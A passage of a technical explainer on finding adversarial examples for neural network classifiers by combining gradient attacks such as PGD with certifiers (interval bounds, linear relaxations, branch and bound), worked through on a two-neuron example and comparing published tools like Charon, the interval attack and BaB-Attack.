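# Using neural network certifiers to find adversarial counterexamples and train on them

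## What an attack finds, what a certifier proves, and what neither settles

A neural network classifier takes an input such as a photograph, computes a score for every possible class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Networks that do well on ordinary test photographs can still fail on nearly identical ones. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of ways to obtain guarantees about neural networks, shows a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

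An attack is a program that searches for an adversarial example near a given input. A certifier, which many papers call a "verifier", tries to prove that none exists. If the proof succeeds, no attack can find one. If it fails, the certifier's calculations still show which parts of the problem it could not prove. Researchers use that information to aim attacks at those parts, and they train networks on the adversarial examples the attacks find.

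### The minimum margin

Attacks and certifiers both need a precise statement of what must not happen. The statement starts from a clean (unaltered) input whose correct class is known. The perturbation region is the set of inputs around it on which the network's answer should not change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses what has become the usual choice, the set of all points in which no coordinate differs from the clean input by more than a distance ε. For a picture, this means that no pixel changes by more than ε, which is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person".

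The margin f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class. The network classifies x correctly when its margin over every wrong class is positive, so with ten classes, all nine margins must be positive. If any margin is below zero, the network misclassifies x. A counterexample is an actual input in the perturbation region with a margin below zero, so "counterexample" and "adversarial example" mean the same thing here.

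Everything then turns on one number, the lowest value that f takes in the region. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, bring many other properties into the same form: they add layers to the end of the network until it has a single output, and the sign of that output's minimum decides the question. An attack bounds the minimum from above, since the minimum cannot be higher than the margin at any input the attack has tried. A certifier bounds it from below, with a number that f provably never goes under:

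lower bound ≤ true minimum ≤ margin at any input tried

An attack refutes robustness at a clean input if it reaches a margin below zero, and a certifier proves robustness there if its lower bound is zero or more. If neither happens, robustness at that input remains unknown. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that a negative lower bound alone permits no conclusion, because the true minimum may lie well above it. A region with a negative lower bound is unverified, meaning it may or may not contain a counterexample, even if an attack finds none.

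### A network small enough to work out by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose margin is

f(x₁, x₂) = b − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with b = 1.5.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise; a neuron is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. The clean input is (0, 0), where the margin is 1.5 and the answer is correct. The perturbation region is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], so ε = 1. (The hidden layer and the square are those of a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang, who put different layers on top.)

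The two diagonals of the square cut it into four triangles of equal area, and f is linear on each. In the right-hand triangle both neurons are on, x₂ cancels, and f = 1.5 − 2x₁. In the top and bottom triangles exactly one neuron is on and f = 1.5 − x₁ − |x₂|. In the left-hand triangle both are off and f is flat at 1.5. The lowest value is −0.5, which f reaches along the whole edge x₁ = 1, so the network is not robust on this square. Counterexamples fill 9/64 of the square, about 14%.

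### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the region, computes the gradient of the margin there, and moves every coordinate by a fixed amount α against the sign of the gradient. If this takes the point outside the region, the attack projects it back by moving each coordinate to the nearest permitted value. It repeats these steps a set number of times.

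xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign ∇f(xₜ) )

Here Π is the projection. Mądry and colleagues write the same update as an ascent on the training loss. This changes nothing in the two-class example, because the loss rises exactly when the margin falls. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the clean input.

On the example network, an attack that starts at (0.2, 0.1) with α = 0.25 succeeds in three steps. Both neurons are on and the gradient is (−2, 0), so the attack moves right, and the margin falls from 1.1 to 0.6, then to 0.1, and then to −0.4 at (0.95, 0.1). Starting in the top or bottom triangle also works, because each step there moves right and outward.

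If the attack starts in the left-hand triangle, however, the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. It ends with a margin of 1.5 and no counterexample, however many steps it takes. The triangle covers a quarter of the square. The same thing happens at the clean input, which is a natural place to start. Both neurons receive exactly 0 there, and although ReLU has no derivative at 0, software usually sets the slope to 0, which makes the gradient zero again.

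The usual remedy is to restart from random points. This works very well on this network, because ten independent uniform starts all land in the flat triangle only about once in a million tries. For networks of realistic size, the evidence is mixed. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. From this and other tests they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse points than PGD does, though they granted that isolated worse points might exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts on a picture of an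 eight, with ε = 0.1, and the network still classified the worst perturbation PGD found as an eight. Exhaustive search found another perturbation of the same size that the network classified as a two. Clustered losses are therefore only weak evidence that the region contains no worse points, though they are good evidence about where gradients lead.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of the certifiers in common use. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weights W and biases c, Gowal and colleagues describe the incoming limits by their midpoint μ and half-width r. The outgoing midpoint is Wμ + c and the half-width is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so IBP can apply it directly to each limit. The whole calculation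 takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the example, the inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], and both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2]. The lowest margin these bounds allow is 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −2.5.

That is two units below the true minimum. Reaching −2.5 would require both neurons to output 2 at once, so x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2. The only solution is (2, 0), which lies outside the square. IBP bounds each neuron correctly but doesn't account for both neurons taking the same two inputs. Gowal and colleagues recover a little of this lost information at the output by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that forms the margin, instead of bounding the two class scores separately. The example already uses that merged form.

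### Linear relaxation

A tighter certifier tracks how neurons depend on the input. It leaves the linear layers unchanged and replaces each ReLU with a relaxation, an easily computed set that contains every value the neuron can produce and usually some it cannot.

Suppose that h, the number going into a ReLU, lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron stays on or stays off throughout the region and needs no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, confine its output z by three inequalities:

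z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of z against h, these constraints enclose a triangle, with the bent line of the ReLU as its two lower sides and a straight chord on top. The network is now a set of linear constraints, so a standard linear programming solver can find the lowest margin they permit. If that margin is positive for every wrong class, no perturbation in the region can change the network's answer, because the relaxation includes every output the real network can produce there.

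Linear programs are slow for large networks. The faster method that Xu and colleagues build on uses only one line per ReLU and works backwards from the output. To bound f from below, it replaces each ReLU that enters f with a negative weight by its upper line, the chord, and each ReLU with a positive weight by a lower line through the origin, with any slope between 0 and 1. Layer by layer, this turns f into a linear function of the input. Setting each input coordinate to whichever end of its range makes that function smaller then gives its minimum over the box.

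For the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the chord is h/2 + 1. Both ReLUs have weight −1 and take the chord:

f ≥ 1.5 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = −0.5 − x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel, just as they do in the real network when both neurons are on. The minimum over the square is −1.5, at x₁ = 1. That is a full unit better than IBP and still a unit too low. At the input (1, 0) both ReLUs receive 1 and really output 1, while the chord allows 1.5. A pair of neurons at 1.5 and 1.5 is a spurious counterexample: it breaks the property inside the relaxation, and no real input produces it. (The input (1, 0) happens to be a genuine counterexample as well, with a margin of −0.5.)

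Xu and colleagues tighten such bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines with gradient steps. The bound in the example uses only upper lines, so there is nothing to adjust, and the linear program also gives −1.5.

Changing b shifts all of these numbers together. The true minimum is b − 2, the linear bound b − 3 and the IBP bound b − 4:

| b | True minimum | Linear bound | IBP bound | Result |
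|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | Not robust; PGD finds a counterexample from most starts |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Robust; neither bound proves it |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Robust; only the linear bound proves it |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Robust; both bounds prove it |

For both b = 1.5 and b = 2.5, PGD started from the clean input finds no counterexample and both bounds are negative, yet only one of the two networks is robust on the square.

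### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides an unverified problem into subproblems and bounds each one separately. The lowest of these bounds is a lower bound for the whole problem. It tends to rise as the subproblems get smaller, because narrower limits on h give a smaller triangle for each ReLU.

In the form that Bunel and colleagues describe, adapted to a yes-or-no question, the program keeps a list of open subproblems and repeats the following:

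1. Take a subproblem from the list and split it.
2. For each part, evaluate the margin at some real inputs, with PGD or any other heuristic. If one is below zero, stop: it is a counterexample.
3. For each part, compute a lower bound from a relaxation. If the bound is above zero, discard the part, since it cannot contain a counterexample. If not, put the part on the list.
4. If the list is empty, stop: the property holds on the whole region.

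A split can cut the region itself, for example by halving the box along its longest side. It can also divide on one unstable neuron, with h ≥ 0 in one part and h ≤ 0 in the other, so that the neuron is linear in each part and needs no triangle. Bunel and colleagues found that cutting the input works well when the network has few inputs, but often poorly for larger image classifiers. Such networks have thousands of input coordinates, so any one cut changes little.

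Splitting on neurons can create an empty case, where one neuron must be on and another off but no input in the region satisfies both conditions. A linear program detects the contradiction. Backward bound propagation alone does not, and can keep returning a negative bound for the empty case. Xu and colleagues showed that the procedure is then no longer complete, meaning that it can fail to reach a definite answer however long it runs. They use a linear-programming solver only where it is needed and run the rest on graphics processors, which made their program about 30 times faster than a basic version that used only linear programs.

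Completeness does not guarantee a short running time. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the number of on/off patterns doubles with every unstable neuron. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools performed in a yearly competition. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, gave 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples and left about 6% of the problems unsolved.

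SuperSimple, an entrant designed as a plain baseline, never splits. It runs PGD and then computes linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with slopes tuned by gradient steps. It found 1,007 counterexamples, fairly close to the winner's count, but only 544 proofs. Splitting cannot explain its whole gap with the winner, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the results list it on 17 benchmarks against the winner's 24. Still, the contrast fits the theory. A plain attack finds most of the counterexamples anyone finds, but linear bounds without splitting, even tuned ones, leave most of the provable problems unproved.

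In practice, both kinds of answer can be wrong. Many certifiers reason about exact real numbers, while networks run in rounded arithmetic, so a margin very close to zero can change sign from one machine to another. For 2026, the organisers let a counterexample overrule another tool's proof only if the input lay exactly inside the stated region and the network violated the property in a fixed reference run, with no tolerance. Certifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, including one for the winner and 94 for the fourth-placed tool.

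### Training on attacks, and three kinds of accuracy

The same minimum margin, seen from the side of training, gives the standard recipe for robust networks. Ordinary training chooses weights θ that make the average loss L small on clean inputs x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues ask instead for weights that make the worst loss in each perturbation region small:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

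S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over the data. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. Adversarial training approximates this min-max problem by running an attack, usually PGD, on every clean input in a batch and taking an ordinary training step on the inputs the attack returns.

The weak point is the inner maximum, because an attack can only underestimate it. If PGD starts from the clean input of the example network, it returns that same clean input, and the training step is the one that ordinary training would have taken. The edge x₁ = 1, where the network fails, contributes nothing. (Certified training errs on the other side, replacing the inner maximum with an upper limit computed from a certifier's bounds.)

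Judging the result requires distinguishing three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a stated attack finds no counterexample. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves robustness. The true share of robust inputs lies between certified accuracy and attack accuracy, both of which depend on the tool used as well as the network. Mądry and colleagues reported an attack accuracy of 46% for their CIFAR-10 network, which a better attack could lower. Certified accuracy depends on the certifier and its time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a linear program, and counted any image still unresolved as a failure.

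The share of inputs that a certifier leaves undecided can be larger than the difference in robustness between two networks. Among the competition's benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks from certified training at ε = 2/255, one wider than the other. The narrower network has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 6.58% of test inputs. The wider network's figures are 85.37%, 60.28% and 14.33%. Depending on how many of the timed-out inputs are robust, the true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust.

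A certifier's failures can therefore guide the search for counterexamples as well as lower a score, so that attacks run only where proof has failed. In the example, a single cut at x₁ = 0 lets the linear bound prove the whole left half of the square, including the flat triangle, so an attack can skip it. The resulting counterexamples can then be used in training, with the aim of leaving fewer regions refuted or unproved without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

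## Splitting the input region and attacking only what stays unverified

A program can find the parts of a perturbation region worth attacking by cutting the region into smaller boxes and trying to certify each one.

The procedure is branch and bound on the input, except that the leftover boxes matter as well as the verdict:

1. Run a cheap attack, such as PGD with a few restarts, on the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
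2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the region. If the bound is zero or more, the region is proved; stop.
3. Otherwise, cut the region into smaller boxes and bound each of them.
4. Drop every box whose bound is zero or more.
5. Attack the boxes that remain, keeping each attack inside its own box. If every attack fails, go back to step 3 with these boxes.

Splitting can help the attack by removing starting points from which the search has no chance of finding a counterexample, and by stopping the search from drifting out of a suspicious area towards a harmless local minimum elsewhere.

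### Two rounds of quartering on the example network

For the example network with b = 1.5, steps 1 and 2 both fail. PGD started at the clean input (0, 0) never moves, and IBP gives a lower bound of −2.5 on the square.

Cutting both coordinates at 0 gives four quarters. In the upper left one, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, so the first ReLU outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5, which proves the quarter. In the upper right one the two sums can reach 2 and 1, and the bound is 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5. The lower quarters mirror the upper ones. A second round of quartering, on the right half only, gives eight boxes of side 0.5:

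| Boxes | IBP bound on each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −2.5 | Split |
| Two left quarters | 0.5 | Proved |
| Two right quarters | −1.5 | Split |
| Four boxes with x₁ from 0 to 0.5 | 0 | Proved |
| Four boxes with x₁ from 0.5 to 1 | −1 | Attack |

Only the strip with x₁ ≥ 0.5, a quarter of the square, is still unverified. It contains every counterexample, and counterexamples fill 9/16 of it, compared with 9/64 of the square. At least one neuron is on at every point in the strip, so every PGD step increases x₁. With α = 0.25, PGD started anywhere in the strip reaches the edge x₁ = 1, where the margin is −0.5, in at most two steps.

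If the program only had to decide whether a counterexample exists, it could have stopped sooner, because PGD from the centre of the upper right quarter, (0.5, 0.5), reaches the counterexample (1, 1) in two steps. Splitting also saves no work on a network this easy. It takes 13 IBP calculations, each requiring about as much computation as two runs of the network, while PGD from a random start in the whole square succeeds three times in four. Splitting helps when good starting points are rare, or when no counterexample exists and the search can end only with a proof.

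The second case arises with b = 2.5, where the network is robust but neither IBP nor the linear bound could prove it on the whole square. Every bound in the table rises by 1, so the bounds for the last four boxes reach 0 and the same 13 calculations prove that the network is robust across the region.

### Charon

*Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a program that uses a loop of this kind. For each box, Charon first runs PGD to make the margin as small as it can. If the margin at the resulting point x* is zero or less, Charon returns x* and stops. Otherwise it tries to certify the box, and if that fails, it splits the box in two and repeats the procedure on each part.

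When PGD fails to find a counterexample, Charon still uses x*, the weakest point PGD found, to decide how to enclose the neurons' values and where to split the input region. It can enclose the values in intervals, as IBP does, or in zonotopes, which are centrally symmetric polytopes that preserve some of the dependence between neurons. It can also use a union of several such sets, which is tighter but slower.

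Anderson and colleagues considered good rules for these decisions too hard to write by hand, so Charon uses a learned policy. The policy takes four numbers as input: the distance from x* to the centre of the box, the margin at x*, the size of the gradient there, and the average side length of the box. A matrix of learned weights turns these into a choice of enclosure and a cut. The cut runs across either the longest side or the input coordinate with the most influence on the correct class's score. It lies somewhere between the centre of the box and x*.

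Anderson and colleagues found the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning parameters when each trial is slow. They scored each setting by how long Charon took on 12 training problems, stopping it after 700 seconds on each and counting any unsolved problem as 1,400 seconds. All 12 problems came from a single five-input network in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They then applied the policy to image classifiers, which they had not used in training it.

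Charon's guarantee depends on a small tolerance δ. Without it, the loop might run forever, because PGD can miss a counterexample in a box of any size. Anderson and colleagues therefore let Charon stop when the margin at x* is at most δ, instead of at most zero. They also require every cut to shrink both parts by at least a fixed factor, and the certifier's output set to shrink in proportion to the box. After enough cuts, the margins in that set differ by less than δ. If the margin at x* is above δ, all the margins in the box are positive and the proof succeeds. Otherwise, Charon returns x*.

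So Charon always ends with either a proof or an input whose margin is at most δ. The proofs are sound, but that input isn't always a counterexample. If b were 2.005, the example network's minimum margin would be 0.005 and the network would be robust, yet with δ = 0.01 Charon could return a point on the right-hand edge. Anyone collecting inputs for adversarial training has to check that each input's margin is below zero.

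The tests covered 602 problems on seven networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. They used "brightening" perturbation regions, in which every pixel above a threshold may take any value between its original brightness and full white, while all other pixels stay fixed. On the 585 problems with fully connected networks, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which splits inputs but runs no attack, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, an exact solver. Charon found counterexamples for 123 of the 585, Reluplex for one and ReluVal for none.

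These counts show that a verification program should include an attack, but not that splitting improved the attack, because they don't separate the counterexamples PGD found on the whole region from those it found only after a split. Anderson and colleagues argue that smaller boxes make success more likely, since PGD can get stuck in local minima, but the comparison doesn't test this.

The evidence for the learned policy has a similar weakness. Where the network was robust, ReluVal solved 35 to 70% of the problems that Charon solved. ReluVal uses fixed splitting rules, but it also encloses the neurons' values in a way that Charon's software did not support. Anderson and colleagues could not test ReluVal's rules inside Charon, so some of the difference may come from the enclosures rather than from learning.

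### The interval attack

A program can also use the certifier's failures without covering the whole region with boxes. *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the interval attack, which draws a small box around the attack's current point and uses the bounds on that box to decide which way to move. It is meant to address a weakness of PGD, which uses the gradient at a single point. That gradient can be flat or misleading even when a counterexample is close.

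Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, take the direction from symbolic interval analysis, a certifier that encloses the network's output between two parallel linear functions of the input. Their shared slope is the interval gradient. For example, if the output lies between 2x and 2x + 3 for every x in [0, 1], the interval gradient is 2. For certifiers whose bounds are not parallel, they suggest averaging the slopes.

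If the box is very small, the interval gradient contains little more than the ordinary gradient, but if the box is too large, the relaxation error can send the search in the wrong direction. The attack therefore starts with a small box and enlarges it by a constant factor until the certifier can't prove it safe or its half-width reaches ε/2. It then takes a step along the interval gradient, projects the result back into the perturbation region as PGD does, and repeats.

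After a set number of these steps, the attack switches to PGD, starting from its current point. The switch is necessary because relaxation error keeps the interval gradient from converging to an exact minimum. PGD then searches for an actual adversarial input in the promising area the certifier has found.

On the example network, this moves the search away from the clean input, where PGD is stuck. For a box of half-width r around (0, 0), replacing each ReLU with a pair of parallel lines bounds f between 1.5 − 2r − x₁ and 1.5 − x₁. Both bounds have slope −1 in x₁ for every r. The box is still verified when it reaches its limit of r = 0.5, and with α = 0.25 the attack then moves to (0.25, 0). Both neurons are active there, and three PGD steps reach (1, 0), where the margin is −0.5.

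Wang and colleagues tested the attack on three MNIST networks that had been through adversarial training, using 1,024 test images and ε = 0.3. They compared it with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), another gradient-based search:

| Network | PGD success rate | CW success rate | Interval attack success rate | Relative gain over PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 43% |
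| Five hidden layers | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 29% |
| Convolutional | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 61% |

The paper gives the second gain as 38%, but that is the gain over CW. With the correct figure, the average gain over PGD is about 44%, not the 47% in the abstract.

For the first two networks, Wang and colleagues gave all three attacks the same running time. On the larger network, 20 steps of the interval attack took as long as about 42,000 PGD steps. The interval attack still found more counterexamples, which is good evidence that the certifier's bounds provided information that extra PGD steps did not.

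Wang and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues had run PGD from 100,000 random starts. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured from their results that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. On two images, PGD found no counterexample from any start, while the interval attack found more than 50,000. This is a clear exception to the conjecture, but it doesn't show how common such images are, because Wang and colleagues chose the two from images where the interval attack had succeeded and PGD had not.

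The gain on the convolutional network depends heavily on how PGD is run. Mądry and colleagues released this network as a public challenge, and the *mnist challenge* leaderboard lists its accuracy under each attack. Accuracy is 92.52% under a single run of PGD with 100 steps and 89.62% with 50 random restarts. The interval attack, entered in January 2019, lowers it to 88.59%, a gain of about one percentage point over PGD with restarts.

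A certifier can help find better starting points for an attack, but attacks without one later lowered this network's accuracy slightly further. In the copy of the leaderboard on ecosyste.ms, the network's accuracy is 88.42% under an improved interval attack and 88.13% under a version of PGD with more varied starting points, submitted in February 2020.

The interval attack's running time is a serious obstacle to using it for training. On a small MNIST network, Wang and colleagues had to train with it for about 15.5 hours to reach an attack accuracy of 80%, 47 times as long as with PGD.

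### Using attacks to save certifier time

The certifier can also use information from the attack to reach a verdict with fewer computationally intensive proof attempts. Any counterexamples to the real network are then a by-product.

*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a certifier that merges neurons to make a smaller network, which over-approximates the original. A property that holds for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. If an exact solver finds a counterexample in the smaller network, the program tries it on the original. If the counterexample is spurious, the program undoes some of the merging and calls the solver again.

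Early in this process the merged network is so crude that counterexamples are easy to find. CLEVEREST therefore runs PGD on it first and calls the solver only when PGD finds nothing. When Zhao and colleagues tested this on 90 problems from the ACAS Xu networks, the average number of solver calls per problem fell from 2.24 to 1.00. That is the minimum, because the property held in all 90 cases and every proof needs at least one call. With a limit of three hours per problem, the number of problems solved rose from 41 to 62. The older program had also returned wrong answers on the merged networks of 28 problems, so not all of the increase comes from speed.

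Zhao and colleagues measured an average speed-up of almost 30 times on a further 900 robustness problems. Nearly all of those networks were not robust, so PGD could usually find a counterexample without the solver. All the tests used networks with five inputs and about 300 neurons, so they provide little evidence about image classifiers.

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) describes a simpler method that came out of a hackathon and doesn't split the input region. It runs a gradient attack for up to ten seconds, then computes certified bounds if the attack fails. On 512 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, the average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds, a reduction of 82%, although the paper reports 85%.

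The speed-up is attributed to the attack settling 40% of the images, which then skipped the certifier. If every certifier run took equally long, skipping 40% of them would reduce the average only to about 0.8 seconds, including the attack time. Either the skipped images would have taken much longer to certify than the rest, or something else differed between the two runs.

Other numbers in the paper are harder to accept. For a network trained with IBP, Deshmukh and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 18% at ε = 0.01 and 78% at ε = 0.08. A proof for the larger region also covers the smaller one, so certified accuracy should fall as ε grows. They drew a new random sample of images for each ε, but sampling can't explain a difference of 60 points. They also present an aircraft-logistics model with 105.8 million parameters as evidence that the method scales, but they tested it on only ten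 problems. Attacking first and then attempting a proof is sensible for the reasons CLEVEREST illustrates, but Veriphi's measurements add little support for that order.

### Where to cut, when to stop, and how to share the time

Splitting can be useless if it cuts along the wrong coordinate. If the example square is cut only along x₂, into horizontal strips, every strip includes part of the edge x₁ = 1 and therefore contains counterexamples, so no certifier can verify any strip. Cutting only along x₁ works better, but how much can be verified depends on the certifier. IBP's bound on a vertical strip with right-hand edge u is −0.5 − 2u, however thin the strip is, so IBP never verifies anything to the right of x₁ = −0.25. With the linear bound, the verified region extends towards x₁ = 0.5 as the strips get thinner. The best cut thus depends on the certifier as well as the network, which is one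 reason to learn the splitting rule, as Charon does.

Cutting a box at its midpoint also wastes information, because the linear bound already shows where in the box the property holds. On the whole square, the bound f ≥ −0.5 − x₁ proves that f ≥ 0 wherever x₁ ≤ −0.5. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses such bounds to trim the box before the next round. One of its methods computes the smallest box that contains everything still unproved, one coordinate at a time. The other takes more computation and uses the bounds as constraints when tightening the limits on individual neurons.

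In the example, the method that needs less compute trims the square to x₁ ≥ −0.5 without splitting it. A new linear bound on the smaller box raises the lower limit on x₁ to about −0.19, and another raises it to just above 0. Repeated trimming converges on x₁ = 1/3 and never passes it, so the program still has to split the box to reach x₁ = 0.5.

Trimming reduces the number of subproblems a proof needs. On ACAS Xu, Zhou and colleagues found that the α,β-CROWN certifier needed 7.2 million subproblems without trimming and 1.5 million with the more compute-intensive trimming method. On another benchmark the number fell by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. On a third it roughly halved, but the running time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds because each subproblem took longer. A trimmed box should help an attack for the same reason that a smaller box does, but Zhou and colleagues measured only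 the effect on proofs.

When to stop splitting depends on what the counterexamples are for. One is enough to show that the property fails, but training may benefit from several in different parts of the region. Trying to map all of them is a mistake, because however finely a program splits a box that crosses the boundary between correct and incorrect answers, some of the pieces will still cross it and can't be verified. A program that keeps splitting therefore needs a time limit or a minimum box size.

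There is less research on how to divide time between attack and proof than on how to choose cuts. The case for attacking the whole region first is strong, because PGD is much faster than certification. Zhao and colleagues used ten restarts of ten steps and found that the attack took negligible time compared with the solver. The case for attacking the smaller boxes is weaker, because a PGD run takes as long on a tiny box as on the whole region, and attacking thousands of boxes takes thousands of times as long. Charon attacks every box before certifying it, so it spends PGD runs on boxes that the certifier would have removed. Certifying first avoids those runs, but the certifier then has to bound some boxes in which PGD would have found a counterexample at once.

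### Growth with the number of inputs

Input splitting becomes impractical when the input has many coordinates. Halving every coordinate of a d-dimensional box once gives 2ᵈ smaller boxes. That is 4 boxes for the example, 32 for an ACAS Xu network, and about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

A program can cut fewer coordinates, but then each cut tightens the bound very little. If a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to all 784 pixels, the uncertainty in its value is the sum of the uncertainties from the pixels, so halving the range of one pixel reduces it by only 1/1,568, or about 0.06%. Tightening the bound noticeably would take hundreds of successive cuts, and every cut doubles the number of boxes.

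The program drops each box once it is proved, which makes it possible to finish, but the number of subproblems gets large even for networks with few inputs. The 7.2 million subproblems on ACAS Xu came from networks with five inputs. Without trimming, α,β-CROWN failed to prove a property of a neural controller that flies a simulated quadrotor within three days. With the more compute-intensive trimming method, Zhou and colleagues completed the proof in about 22 hours, using 1.1 billion subproblems.

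Charon's success on images is consistent with this, because a brightening region leaves every pixel at or below the threshold fixed. Only the bright pixels can vary, and most of an MNIST image is black background. When every pixel can change, as in the usual perturbation region, certifiers generally split on whether neurons are on or off instead of on the pixels.

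## Searching neuron on/off patterns when the input has many dimensions

Certifiers for image classifiers usually split on whether neurons are on or off, because an image has too many pixels to split on their input ranges. Each split eliminates one ReLU's relaxation error, and enough splits eliminate it for the whole network.

For a fixed on/off pattern of the neurons, the network is a linear function on the part of the region where that pattern occurs. Finding the lowest margin there is a linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly. A program can therefore search for a counterexample by looking for a pattern whose linear program has a minimum below zero.

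A network with 512 ReLUs has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, on/off patterns, but a search doesn't have to check each one. In a small input region, many neurons are stable, meaning always on or always off, and many combinations of the others never occur. A positive lower bound for a partly fixed pattern also rules out counterexamples in every completion of that pattern.

### The four patterns of the example network

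The example network has two neurons, so it has four on/off patterns, one for each triangle of the square. When both neurons are off, the margin is 1.5 everywhere, so that triangle contains no counterexample. The margin reaches −0.5 in each of the other three triangles. It does so along the edge x₁ = 1 when both neurons are on, at (1, 1) when only the first is on, and at (1, −1) when only the second is on.

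A program meets these patterns after first bounding the partly fixed ones:

| States fixed | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| First neuron on | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| First neuron off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both on | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First on, second off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First off, second on | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both off | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For b = 2.5, every entry rises by 1. This proves the case with the first neuron off, and the other case needs one more split. Five linear bounds are enough to prove the whole square.

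### The attack as a mixed-integer program

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, turn this search into an attack called BaB-Attack. They start from a known way of writing the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. With h for the neuron's input, z for its output, and l and u for the limits on h, the constraints are:

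z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u·s, z ≤ h − l(1 − s), s = 0 or 1.

If s = 0, the third constraint forces z to 0 and the second then keeps h at or below 0. If s = 1, the fourth constraint gives z ≤ h, so z = h. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the triangle relaxation, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring s to be either 0 or 1.

With unlimited time, a mixed-integer solver would find the lowest margin in the region, and no attack can do better. In practice, it can take hours on a small network. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the solver doesn't use the network's structure, can't make use of inputs that faster attacks have already found, and runs on CPUs instead of GPUs.

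### How BaB-Attack searches

BaB-Attack runs two searches in parallel. One runs on a GPU, starts with no neurons fixed, and fixes more as it goes. The other runs on CPU cores and starts from inputs that are nearly counterexamples.

The downward search is a beam search, which keeps a limited number of subproblems at each stage and drops the rest. It fixes eight more neurons in every possible combination, so each subproblem splits into 256. The α,β-CROWN certifier computes a lower bound for each new subproblem in one batch. BaB-Attack discards those with positive bounds and draws a random sample of the others to expand next. GPU memory limits the sample size.

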